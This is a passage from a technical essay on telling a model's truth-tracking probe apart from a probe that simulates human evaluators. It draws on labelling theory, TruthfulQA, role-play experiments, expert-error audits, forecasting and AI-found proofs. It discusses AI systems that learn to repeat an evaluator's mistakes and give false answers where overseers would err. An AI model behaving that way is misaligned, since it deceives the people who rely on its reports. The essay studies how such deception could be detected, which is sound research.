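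Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistakes learnable if, given what the AI can observe, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. Suppose an engineer scores an AI's judgements about whether programs are correct. If the engineer misses one flaw in ten at random, the most likely verdict on a flawed program is still "incorrect". But if the engineer always misses one type of flaw, the most likely verdict on programs with that flaw is "correct", and an AI can learn this mistake.

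If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every AI that earns the highest possible reward will give the evaluator's answer in those cases, even when it has better information. This follows almost immediately from the definition of the reward, which depends on matching the evaluator. The result covers only AIs that reach the maximum. Ordinary training might still produce an honest AI that matches 99% of the labels and falls just short.

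Another theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer then earn the same reward in training. If the training method selects AIs only by reward, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator, and this AI will give false answers wherever the evaluator would be wrong.

Friedl and colleagues call this an impossibility theorem, but it rules out only a guarantee that training will produce the honest AI. It doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong, and it doesn't apply to a method that favors the honest AI, for example because it favors simpler computations. The proofs also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both.

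A search for truth probes uses a model's activations as well as its answers, so the theorem doesn't cover the search. But the same reasoning applies to the later choice between T and H if the two agree on every labelled question.

Better labellers may help more with choosing a probe than with training an AI. Christiano and colleagues imagined a trusted person who secretly tampers with the vault's camera and then supplies the correct label. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get this case wrong. But training could produce a reporter that simulates a very thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of. This reporter would match the new labels and still miss a trick that no person could understand. When choosing a probe, H is already in the model and stays the same whoever supplies the labels, so better labels could still eliminate it. The model may also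 have a feature that tracks the better labeller, but that would be a separate candidate.

### What a few good labels are worth

A researcher who can get reliable labels on disagreements needs very few of them. Suppose the researcher has two probes, doesn't know which is T, and considers the two possibilities equally likely. Assume that T is right whenever the probes disagree, and that a label on a disagreement is correct with probability $q$. The label then matches T with probability $q$ and H with probability $1-q$. By Bayes' rule, each label multiplies the odds in favour of the probe it matches by

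$$\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the labels are independent, the researcher multiplies these factors together:

| $q$ | Odds for the matching probe after one label | Odds after three agreeing labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 6,859 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 3 to 7 | about 1 to 13 |

At $q = 0.95$, two labels for one probe and one for the other give odds of 19 to 1 in favor of the first probe, because one of the two cancels the opposing label. At $q = 0.5$, the labels carry no information. Below that, a label is evidence against the probe it matches. A researcher who knew that $q$ was 0.3 could reverse the labels, but one who assumed it was 0.95 would probably end up confident in the wrong probe.

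The relevant number is $q$, the labellers' accuracy where the probes disagree, which may be very different from their overall accuracy. In the example with 9,000 statements, the labels are 99% accurate overall, but $q$ is zero.

The number of disagreements can sometimes set a lower bound on $q$. Suppose there are still 90 errors among the 9,000 labels, but the probes disagree on 450 statements. Even if all 90 errors fall on disagreements, 360 of the 450 labels are correct, so $q$ is at least 0.8. If the probes disagree on 90 statements or fewer, all of those labels could be wrong, so $q$ could be as low as 0. If there are more disagreements than labelling errors, then H isn't a perfect copy of the labellers or T is sometimes wrong, because a perfect copy and an always-correct T would disagree only on the labelling errors.

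Mistakes by the model weaken the evidence. If T is right on 90% of disagreements and $q$ is 0.95 whether or not T is right, a label matches T with probability $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$. Three labels that match T then give odds of about 232 to 1, which is still strong evidence.

Dependence between labels can be a bigger problem. Suppose three labellers learned the answers from the same textbook, which has a 5% chance of being wrong on all the questions. If they make no other errors, their three labels together provide evidence of 19 to 1, the same as a single label. It would be safer to choose disagreements on unrelated subjects and settle them by different methods.

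### Labellers who decline to answer

Active learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing which examples to label. Many of its methods keep a set $V$ of classifiers that remain possible given the labels so far. *Activized Learning* (2011) defines the region of disagreement as the examples on which some two members of $V$ give different answers:

$$\text{DIS}(V) = \{x : h_1(x) \ne h_2(x) \text{ for some } h_1, h_2 \in V\}$$

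A label outside the region where the probes in $V$ disagree doesn't help distinguish between them. If $V$ contains only T and H, this region is $D$. The standard advice is to request labels there, which assumes that someone can provide them.

Nguyen and colleagues studied learning from a labeller who sometimes abstains, returning no label. Their learner can make a fixed number of requests, and an abstention uses one up. Asking again doesn't help, because the same labeller will abstain on the same example. This seems realistic for the questions on which T and H disagree, since someone who can't tell whether the diamond is real still won't be able to tell when asked a second time.

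In their method, a label updates the probabilities of the competing classifiers, while an abstention updates only the estimate of where the labeller abstains. Suppose there are two possible labels, which the learner considers equally likely, and the estimated chance of abstention is $r$. One of their two methods gives the request a value of

$$1 - r^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)^2$$

The value is 0.5 if the labeller is certain to answer and zero if the labeller is certain to abstain, even if the question divides T and H perfectly. It peaks at about 0.67 when $r$ is one third, because the learner also gains from finding out whether the labeller will answer.

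Nguyen and colleagues tested their methods on sorting online posts by topic, such as motorcycles or baseball, with a simulated labeller. When the labeller abstained on the hardest posts, their methods beat the alternatives only if the share of abstentions was between 20 and 40%. Otherwise, neither their methods nor ordinary active learning did much better than choosing posts at random. But with a good advance estimate of where the labeller would abstain, their methods beat all the others. This suggests recording which kinds of question people have settled before, and looking for disagreements between probes on questions of those kinds. The experiments trained classifiers over hundreds of label requests, so the loss of efficiency may matter less to someone who needs three labels.

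Looking for disagreement can also lead a learner towards examples with unreliable labels, which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) calls "noise-seeking". The paper proposes letting the learner abstain instead of the labeller. The resulting algorithm needs far fewer labels and abstains only where the two possible labels are almost equally likely. That is reasonable when the examples are ambiguous, but whether the diamond is in the vault has a definite answer, and an overseer needs to know it.

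An abstention is at least less harmful than a wrong label. In *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) studied a learner trying to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from 0 to 1. They compared a labeller who sometimes abstains with one who gives a random label in the same proportion of cases. If the learner needs about $n$ requests to locate the point to a given precision with the first labeller, it needs about $n^2$ with the second, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A search that takes 100 requests with abstentions could therefore take 10,000 with random labels.

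Abstentions can be informative in this problem. If the labeller abstains more often near the boundary, the learner can find the boundary from the abstentions alone, without using any labels. If the rate is flat, say 68% throughout a stretch around the boundary, the learner cannot tell from the abstentions where in that stretch the boundary lies. Statements about the world have no such ordering from false to true, so a labeller's "I don't know" shows where human knowledge ends but not which answer is right.

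Both analyses also assume a limit on how often a labeller is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues assume that every label given is correct. Yan and colleagues allow errors, but assume that no more than half the labels for any input are wrong. A labeller who shares H's misconceptions breaks both assumptions, because they answer confidently and are wrong on nearly every disagreement. Choosing better questions won't help if the same labeller answers all of them.

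## Common misconceptions that experts can correct

If H tracks what most people believe, a popular misconception can make T and H disagree, and a specialist can supply the label.

### One misconception and three candidates

A familiar misconception is that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. Suppose a search has returned three probes, and the researcher thinks each is equally likely to be T. One of them is T, another tracks the typical person's belief, and another tracks the best expert's. With invented outputs for the statement "Cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis", the result might look like this:

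| Probe | Output | After a rheumatologist labels the statement false |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.05 | Stays |
| H for the typical person | 0.85 | Goes |
| H for the best expert | 0.05 | Stays |

If the rheumatologist's label is right with probability 0.95, the typical-person probe's chance of being T falls from one third to about 2.6%, and the other two rise to 48.7% each. A label on another misconception would bring the typical-person probe's chance close to zero, but even a thousand more would not separate the other two, because they give the same answer every time.

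The misconception also has to be one that most people hold. If only three people in ten believe it, a probe for the typical answer outputs "false", just as T does. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared people's and language models' answers to 28 items about autism. People got 36.2% wrong on average, which suggests that the majority was right about most items. The models, all older ones such as GPT-4, got 44.8% wrong. They tended to reject well-documented fallacies but get subtler points wrong. The study tested written answers rather than probe outputs, but if a model's internal belief is also wrong, the expert's label will count against T.

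### A benchmark of misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known collection of such questions, with 817 in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The questions are designed to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. Arithmetic errors are different. When asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 answered 14812 (the product is 152,643). A model that fits its training text better should make fewer arithmetic errors but produce more imitative falsehoods, because people do write those falsehoods.

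Lin and colleagues began with questions that they thought some people would answer falsely. They tested these on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them. Each question has true and false reference answers and a source, such as a Wikipedia page.

In early results, now outdated, the best model, GPT-3 with a helpful prompt, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. "I don't know" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years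 of bad luck.

By January 2025 this trend had disappeared. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) had models choose between one true and one false answer. They judged that the strongest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Scores also seemed to improve with size in models trained only to predict text, although further training improved them much more. Strong models can now give most of these corrections, and a 2025 method that uses no labels did about as well on TruthfulQA as training on human labels.

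The 94% human score on TruthfulQA came from one person with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question. A candidate that tracks what people would answer with a search engine would therefore agree with T on nearly all the questions. The benchmark mainly separates T from a candidate that tracks what they would answer without looking anything up.

### Probes that learn how a correction sounds

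A probe can also do well on TruthfulQA without tracking anyone's belief. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. Evans and colleagues made the two-answer version in response, but it has a similar weakness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) fitted a classifier to six features of the answer's wording, including its length, how much it hedges and how many negations it contains. Without seeing the questions, the classifier picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This makes sense, since the right answer to a question about a myth is often "No".

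So the candidate probes may include one that tracks whether an answer sounds like a correction, and that probe will often score well against an expert's labels on TruthfulQA. To test how much this matters, Namjoo and colleagues trained probes on the internal representations of nine models, most of them small, using the full TruthfulQA. They then tried the probes on 131 new pairs of answers about the same misconceptions, with the style reversed. The false answer was longer and included negation and hedging, while the true answer was a bare assertion.

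Five of the nine probes did worse than chance. The one on Llama-3.2-3B got only 26.7% right. Namjoo and colleagues also trained probes on 476 of the original 790 pairs, chosen so that wording gave almost no clue to the answer. The Llama probe improved to 45.0%, and four others also improved significantly. On neutral factual questions with no reversed cues, the probes trained on the full set scored between 53% and 68%, so they weren't especially good at detecting truth even without those cues.

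A researcher choosing between T and H can avoid this problem by wording some of the misconceptions so that the true answer is a plain assertion. A model that has already seen the answers is harder to deal with. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that TruthfulQA has leaked into training data, and a model that has memorised the answer key could represent "the official answer" as well as the true one.

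### Models playing people from the past

People in past eras held many misconceptions that almost nobody now shares. Sturgeon and colleagues used them to test whether a model that plays a historical character adopts the character's beliefs. The characters were ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a 1930s radio engineer.

For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false by today's consensus but which the character would probably have accepted. For Darwin, set in about 1882, one such statement is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. The model also wrote 120 "era-false" statements, which the character would have recognised as false, including invented events and myths already debunked by then. Half the statements of each kind concerned the character's own field and half were general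 knowledge. A newer Claude model then audited the statements.

Both kinds of statement are false today, so a truth probe should score them about equally, while a probe for what people believed at the time should score them differently. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a truth probe to 800 true and 800 false statements from a standard collection, then applied it to the historical statements. The scores below are averages, and a higher score means the probe rates a statement as more likely to be true.

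| Statements | True today? | Believed then? | Truth-probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-true | Yes | Yes | +0.41 |
| Era-believed | No | Yes | −1.10 |
| Era-false | No | No | −0.97 |

The era's mistaken beliefs scored slightly lower than the claims it rejected, so the probe gave them no credit for having once been popular. Sturgeon and colleagues then trained another probe to tell era-believed statements from era-false ones, and it was 95.2% accurate. To compare its direction $v$ with the truth probe's direction $u$, they computed the cosine of the angle between them:

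$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it was −0.003, which is closer to 0 than the value of about 0.023 that two random directions might give. The model therefore contains information about what an era would have believed, and the truth probe doesn't use it.

This is encouraging for telling T from H, but the right angle is partly a result of the experiment's design. The era-belief probe was trained only on false statements, so truth could not help it tell them apart. A full human-belief candidate would also have to output "true" for the many truths that the era accepted, so its direction would probably have more in common with the truth direction. The two sets of statements also differ in kind, so a probe could do well by separating superseded theories from invented events, without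 representing what anybody believed. Sturgeon and colleagues treat the era-belief direction as partly a topic direction, and they later removed it from the activations to check that it didn't explain their results.

The main experiments gave the models characters to play. With a detailed prompt, Llama 3.3 70B took on the character's identity in every test. The prompt lowered truth-probe scores overall, but for all 15 characters it lowered them less for statements believed in the character's era than for statements considered false then. So even a prompt moves the truth probe slightly towards the character's view, though not nearly enough for the probe to classify the aether's existence as true.

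Deeper training had a larger effect. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training Llama on 300 answers written in character raised era-believed statements by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14.2% of the time when challenged. Open Character Training, a longer procedure that starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview, raised them by 0.12, and the model defended them 62.3% of the time. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model on bad medical advice, which can make a model broadly malicious (emergent misalignment). In this model, false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims they tested. If training can make a model adopt a character's worldview, T will shift with that worldview and disagree less often with a probe for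 the character's beliefs.

Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than belief. They also note that an outdated theory is a plausible-sounding falsehood, unlike the plain facts and errors in the probe's training data. The table gives some reason to doubt that the probe tracks likelihood alone, since old books contain plenty of claims about the aether and none about an event a model has just invented. Another difficulty is that they fitted the probe to plain text and then applied it to text in a chat format. In Llama, the probe ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time at layer 56, but it did no better than chance between layers 24 and 30, and several of the supporting analyses use layer 30.

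The models' behaviour provides some independent support. When challenged, models trained on answers in character defended a statement about 7% of the time if its probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of the time if it was one standard deviation above. The relationship is weak, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 characters.

### The expert candidate survives

The best physicists of 1882 believed in the aether, so a modern label can rule out a probe that tracks what experts believed then. The labels in the role-play study come from today's consensus, so they can't rule out a probe that tracks what today's experts believe.

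TruthfulQA has the same limitation. It compares its standard of truth to the one used for scientific articles or Wikipedia, and nearly every famous misconception has a published correction, so a probe for what informed people write would match the labels as well as T does. Asking a better expert leaves the same problem, because there may also be a probe for what that expert would say.

The surviving candidate, a probe that tracks the judgments of the best experts, would be valuable because it would show when a model was repeating a myth or flattering a user. But like the human simulator in the vault, it would fail where the model has information that no expert has.

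A more hopeful possibility is that the model has no separate expert feature, so the surviving probe would be T. Truth and expert opinion agree so often that a model may gain little by storing both. Labels on misconceptions can't settle this, because they would be the same either way. To separate T from the expert candidate, a researcher needs questions that experts in general get wrong and someone who can show that the experts are wrong.

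### How often experts are wrong

Audits of the exams that experts write for AI systems have found that experts make many mistakes on hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used exam assembled from specialists' questions. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for research, estimated that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions had wrong or misleading answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully. The exam's organisers later put the figure at an estimated 18%.

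Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation or notation. But defective answers were usually wrong rather than vague or incomplete, including 89% of those in mathematics and 97% in biology and medicine.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty members and graduate researchers examined the 98 physics questions on the exam for which the grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol as wrong. They traced 86 of these failures to a faulty question or reference answer and four to a grading mistake. The model was at fault in only eight. They also found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in a separate condensed matter theory benchmark written by specialists in the field.

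Excluding the four grading mistakes, the model conflicted with the experts' answer key in 94 cases, and the key was a sound label in only eight of them. A researcher who trusted the key and used these conflicts to choose a probe could easily eliminate T.

The proportion is so high partly because the auditors looked only at questions the model had apparently failed. At least 86 (43%) of all 202 physics questions in the comparison were faulty. In some of those 86 cases the model was not right either, because the question was ambiguous or left out a necessary assumption.

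These errors show that a single expert's answer isn't always a trusted label. But most are probably slips by individual authors, which a probe for the best expert's belief wouldn't repeat. That probe would disagree with T only where experts generally share a mistake.

Zhai and colleagues describe one mistake that might qualify. It concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a "draft" model propose each token for a "target" model to accept or reject. The question asked how often the target accepts a proposal if both are the same model. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because the two run slightly different calculations on the hardware and get slightly different probabilities. But the question was about the algorithm itself, which accepts a token $t$ with probability

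$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}(t)}{P_{\text{draft}}(t)}\right)$$

With identical models the two probabilities are equal, so $r$ is exactly 1. If most engineers would make the same mistake as the question's author, T and the expert candidate could disagree on this question, and a careful derivation would supply the label. Nobody has shown that most engineers would make this mistake, but a survey could test it. Similar surveys on other corrected questions might reveal a few mistakes that whole fields share.

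However, the corrections may not be independent of the models. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark whose expert contributors could see how models had answered their questions. Many then revised the questions, and sometimes their own answers. This probably made the labels more accurate, but an expert who changes an answer after reading a model's argument may have adopted the model's mistake. The label would then count in favour of T for the wrong reason. Specialists would avoid this by working out the answer before seeing the model's.

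## Questions settled by records, later events or proofs

An expert's label can be mistaken, and an expert who has read the model's argument may have adopted the model's mistake. Both risks are smaller if the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about the question. Such a label can come from a record written by someone who knew the answer, a later event that reveals it or, in mathematics, a proof.

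### Answers that someone wrote down

Most people can't reliably tell from a blog post whether a man or a woman wrote it. But the author may have stated their gender in a profile, and a researcher who has the profile can label the post without being able to tell from the text.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes an experiment on this question, using the label-free method that far outperformed CCS on TruthfulQA. Wen, Ankner and colleagues call the method Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work. ICM starts from unlabelled statements and searches for a set of labels that fit together, scoring each set in two ways.

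The first score, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. The model reads every labelled statement except one, and the score uses the probability it gives to the missing label. For a labelled set $D$ of statements $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, this is

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right)$$

If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.42. If it gives each of them 0.5, the sum is about −2.77. A high score suggests that the labels follow a single rule that the model recognises. But a set in which every label is "true" is also easy to predict, so the method subtracts the number of contradictions, $I(D)$:

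$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The contradictions are simple, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct.

The paper illustrates the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Of the 16 ways to label them, four contain no contradictions, and two of those follow a consistent rule, either "more harmless" or its opposite. CCS couldn't distinguish between two such readings. ICM can, because the model receives the words "true" and "false" along with the statements and assigns one reading a higher probability.

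Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total score rises. Early on it also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it recover from a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

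In the blog experiment, the task was to pick the man's post from a pair, one written by a man and one by a woman. The bloggers had reported their own gender. The researchers chose this task to study a skill that models already have, not to improve it. Five experienced native speakers got 60% right on a sample of 100 test pairs. A Llama model trained on its own ICM labels got 79.7%, and one trained on the reported genders got 80.5%. The model already had nearly all the skill that correct labels could bring out, while the people did little better than chance.

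Suppose, then, that T is right on 80% of such pairs, that H tracks the annotators and is right on 60%, and that their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 pairs, one would expect:

| | H right | H wrong |
|---|---|---|
| T right | 48 | 32 |
| T wrong | 12 | 8 |

The probes disagree on 44 pairs, and the record matches T on 32 of them. Each label multiplies the odds in favour of T by about 2.7 if it matches T, and divides them by about 2.7 if it matches H. On average, about ten disagreements would bring the odds to 100 to 1. People could not have supplied these labels by reading the posts, so these pairs are an exception to the argument that disagreements have no trusted labels.

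The calculation is hypothetical, because the experiment trained whole models and did not compare a truth probe with a probe for the annotators' guesses. The posts and profiles could also have been in Llama's training text, which the researchers could not inspect. If so, the model might partly be recalling the record.

Some official answers are also other people's opinions. In Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses, the correct answer was whichever response most of four people preferred, so a probe for majority opinion would be right by definition. ICM reached 68.0% on this set, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels. The team also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses and train a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant without human labels. It matched an assistant trained on human labels overall, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Another model trained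 to rate responses scored the assistants, so this result is also little evidence about truth.

In another test, the researchers decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favours the sun. A record can exist for a question on which the model has no matching view, and then the label can't help to identify T. ICM also has no built-in preference for truth over popular belief, since a set of labels that marked every popular myth as true might be just as predictable. (Stress tests from 2026 come up in "Choosing between probes without knowing the true answer".)

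### Waiting for the outcome

Suppose a researcher freezes a model's weights on 1 March. The researcher then runs T and H on thousands of statements about the next three months, such as "The central bank will cut interest rates by 1 June", stores the outputs and keeps the statements on which the two probes differ most. Nobody can label these statements in March, but the researcher can look up the answers in June.

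For this purpose, let H output the probability that people would give to the event. Forecasts are seldom close to 0 or 1, so a single outcome usually settles little. If T outputs $p_T$ and H outputs $p_H$, the outcome multiplies the odds that T's probabilities are the accurate ones by

$$\frac{p_T}{p_H} \ \text{ if the event happens,} \qquad \frac{1-p_T}{1-p_H} \ \text{ if it doesn't}$$

If T gives a rate cut a probability of 0.7 and the other probe gives it 0.4, a cut multiplies the odds in favor of T by 1.75, and no cut halves them. If T's probabilities are accurate, it takes about 25 such questions on average to reach odds of 100 to 1. With outputs of 0.55 and 0.5, it takes about 900. As with other labels, the questions should be unrelated, so twenty forecasts that all depend on the same recession would not be suitable.

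The method works only if the model forecasts better than the people H tracks. Until recently, the best human forecasters were ahead. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed by 20 points per question. By summer 2026, the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

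ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. One system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. The superforecasters' own predictions dated from 2024, however, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that this measures improving machines against a frozen human baseline. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.)

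If T and H make different forecasts but are equally accurate overall, the outcomes won't help in choosing between them. A probe for what an ordinary person would predict should be easier to rule out than one for what a superforecaster would predict, just as with popular misconceptions.

A probe that tracks market prices would be even harder to rule out. Systems on ForecastBench receive the current price with each market question. Dominus (2026) reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 scored worse than that price, and that none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. If T departs from the market price as these systems did, the market probe will tend to match outcomes better, and the researcher could discard T.

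The leading systems also search for news, combine several models and revise their answers. A probe reads the activations of one model, whose internal estimate may be less accurate than the system's final forecast.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) used the outcomes of events to train probes on an eight-billion-parameter forecasting model. The probes predicted whether each of the model's forecasts would turn out to be correct. The model was overconfident. When it stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. On average, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the best-calibrated probe. The probe and the stated confidence were about equally good at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones, so the probe's advantage was in calibration. The experiment shows that later events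 can supply labels on a large scale, but none of its probes tracked what people believed.

### Proofs that are easier to check than to find

People can confirm answers that they could not have found, because checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only a few seconds to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Proofs are similar. If a proof has 50 steps with ten plausible choices at each, there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences to search, but anyone who has the finished proof need only check 50 steps.

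In October 2026, a proof of this kind overturned two assumptions that many theoretical computer scientists relied on. The first was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of $n$ whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. A well-known method takes about $n^2$ steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could reduce the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount. The second was about all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of $n$ points. The standard method takes about $n^3$ steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could reduce the exponent below 3 by any fixed amount.

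An internal model at Anthropic found a proof that both hypotheses are false. Alman and Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*. The new methods take about $n^{1.9992}$ steps for 3SUM and $n^{2.9995}$ for APSP. For a list of a billion numbers, $n^{1.9992}$ is less than 2% smaller than $n^2$, ignoring constant factors. Nobody could have discovered that the hypotheses were false by timing programs, so only a proof could have supplied the label.

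Earlier opinion on both hypotheses is unusually well documented. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch, reproduces a draft from two years earlier in which he describes both as widely believed and agrees with that opinion. In February, eight months before the 3SUM hypothesis was refuted, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2026) described it as central to their field in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*. A probe for expert belief would presumably have output "true" for both hypotheses. Gasarch had expected four well-known assumptions to hold. By November, AI systems had refuted three of them, and the fourth had turned out to be true. These errors look like the kind that whole fields share, which a researcher needs to separate T from a probe for the best experts' belief.

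The Riemann hypothesis is a more famous but less useful example. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed, and states that apart from some known exceptions, every point where the function equals zero has real part one half. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, Anthropic's model. But most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true, so T and a probe for their belief would probably both have output "true", and the proof could not have told them apart.

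This proof shows how little a label can depend on human understanding. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Volunteers certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker took just over three minutes on 64 processor threads and another took about 28 minutes on 80. Meanwhile, Rubinstein was still working on an explanation for human readers in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and left 13 statements to be proved.

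People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the formal statement is false. According to the post, about 38 of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 had code that did not state the main result. This problem did not arise for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's mathematics library already contained a short statement of it that experts had vetted.

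The checking programs can have faults too. People found several in 2026, and some worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes one response, a checker that comes with a proof that it is correct. This checker was one of several checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

These results show that a question no human could settle can still get a trusted label. None of the accounts of these results includes a comparison between probes.

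### Whether the model had an answer beforehand

A proof can distinguish T from H only if the model's belief already differed from people's when the researcher ran the probes. A model that finds a proof after a long search may have had no belief before it started. Or it may have shared the experts' belief, because it was trained on their papers. If T and H both output "true" for the 3SUM hypothesis, its refutation shows that both were wrong and gives no reason to prefer either.

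An informal experiment after the refutation suggests that the second possibility is realistic. One of the two people who wrote up the proof gave two public Claude models published papers and some old notes on the key idea. Within half an hour, both models refuted a related group of conjectures. After two more prompts, they had also refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, but they expressed doubt about the result because it seemed so unlikely. Without the notes, neither model could refute even the related conjectures in three attempts, and in one attempt the model wrote that it didn't think that approach could work. The models' activations may have contained information that these written answers don't show, but the answers give no sign that the models already had the answer without the notes.

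Forecasting looks more promising in this respect. Sarfati and colleagues had a larger version of their model answer without written reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, its answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning. The model stated nearly the same confidence either way, and reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. A probe could therefore find a settled belief on many of these questions before the model starts to reason.

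In mathematics, the belief may form later. In earlier work reviewed in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), probes read a model's activations just after it had read a question. They predicted better than chance whether the model would answer trivia correctly, but did less well on mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues had more success with mathematics when they read the activations just before the final answer. For an open model with no extra training, their probe ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the best alternative without a probe.

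So a researcher could wait until the model has finished its search and then run T and H on the original statement. T might then output "false" for the 3SUM hypothesis. A probe that tracks the beliefs of theorists who haven't seen the proof should still output "true", and checking the proof would show which probe to keep. But the text the model has just processed includes the proof, so H could also output "false" if it tracks what a person would believe after reading that text.

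### What people will believe once the evidence is in

A model might also represent what people will eventually believe, after they have looked up the record, seen the outcome or checked the proof. A probe for this eventual belief would be very hard to distinguish from T. Suppose T is right about each of the statements below:

| Statement | People's belief now | Their eventual belief | T |
|---|---|---|---|
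| A man wrote this post (he did) | False | True | True |
| The bank will cut rates by June (it does) | False | True | True |
| The 3SUM hypothesis holds (it doesn't) | True | False | False |
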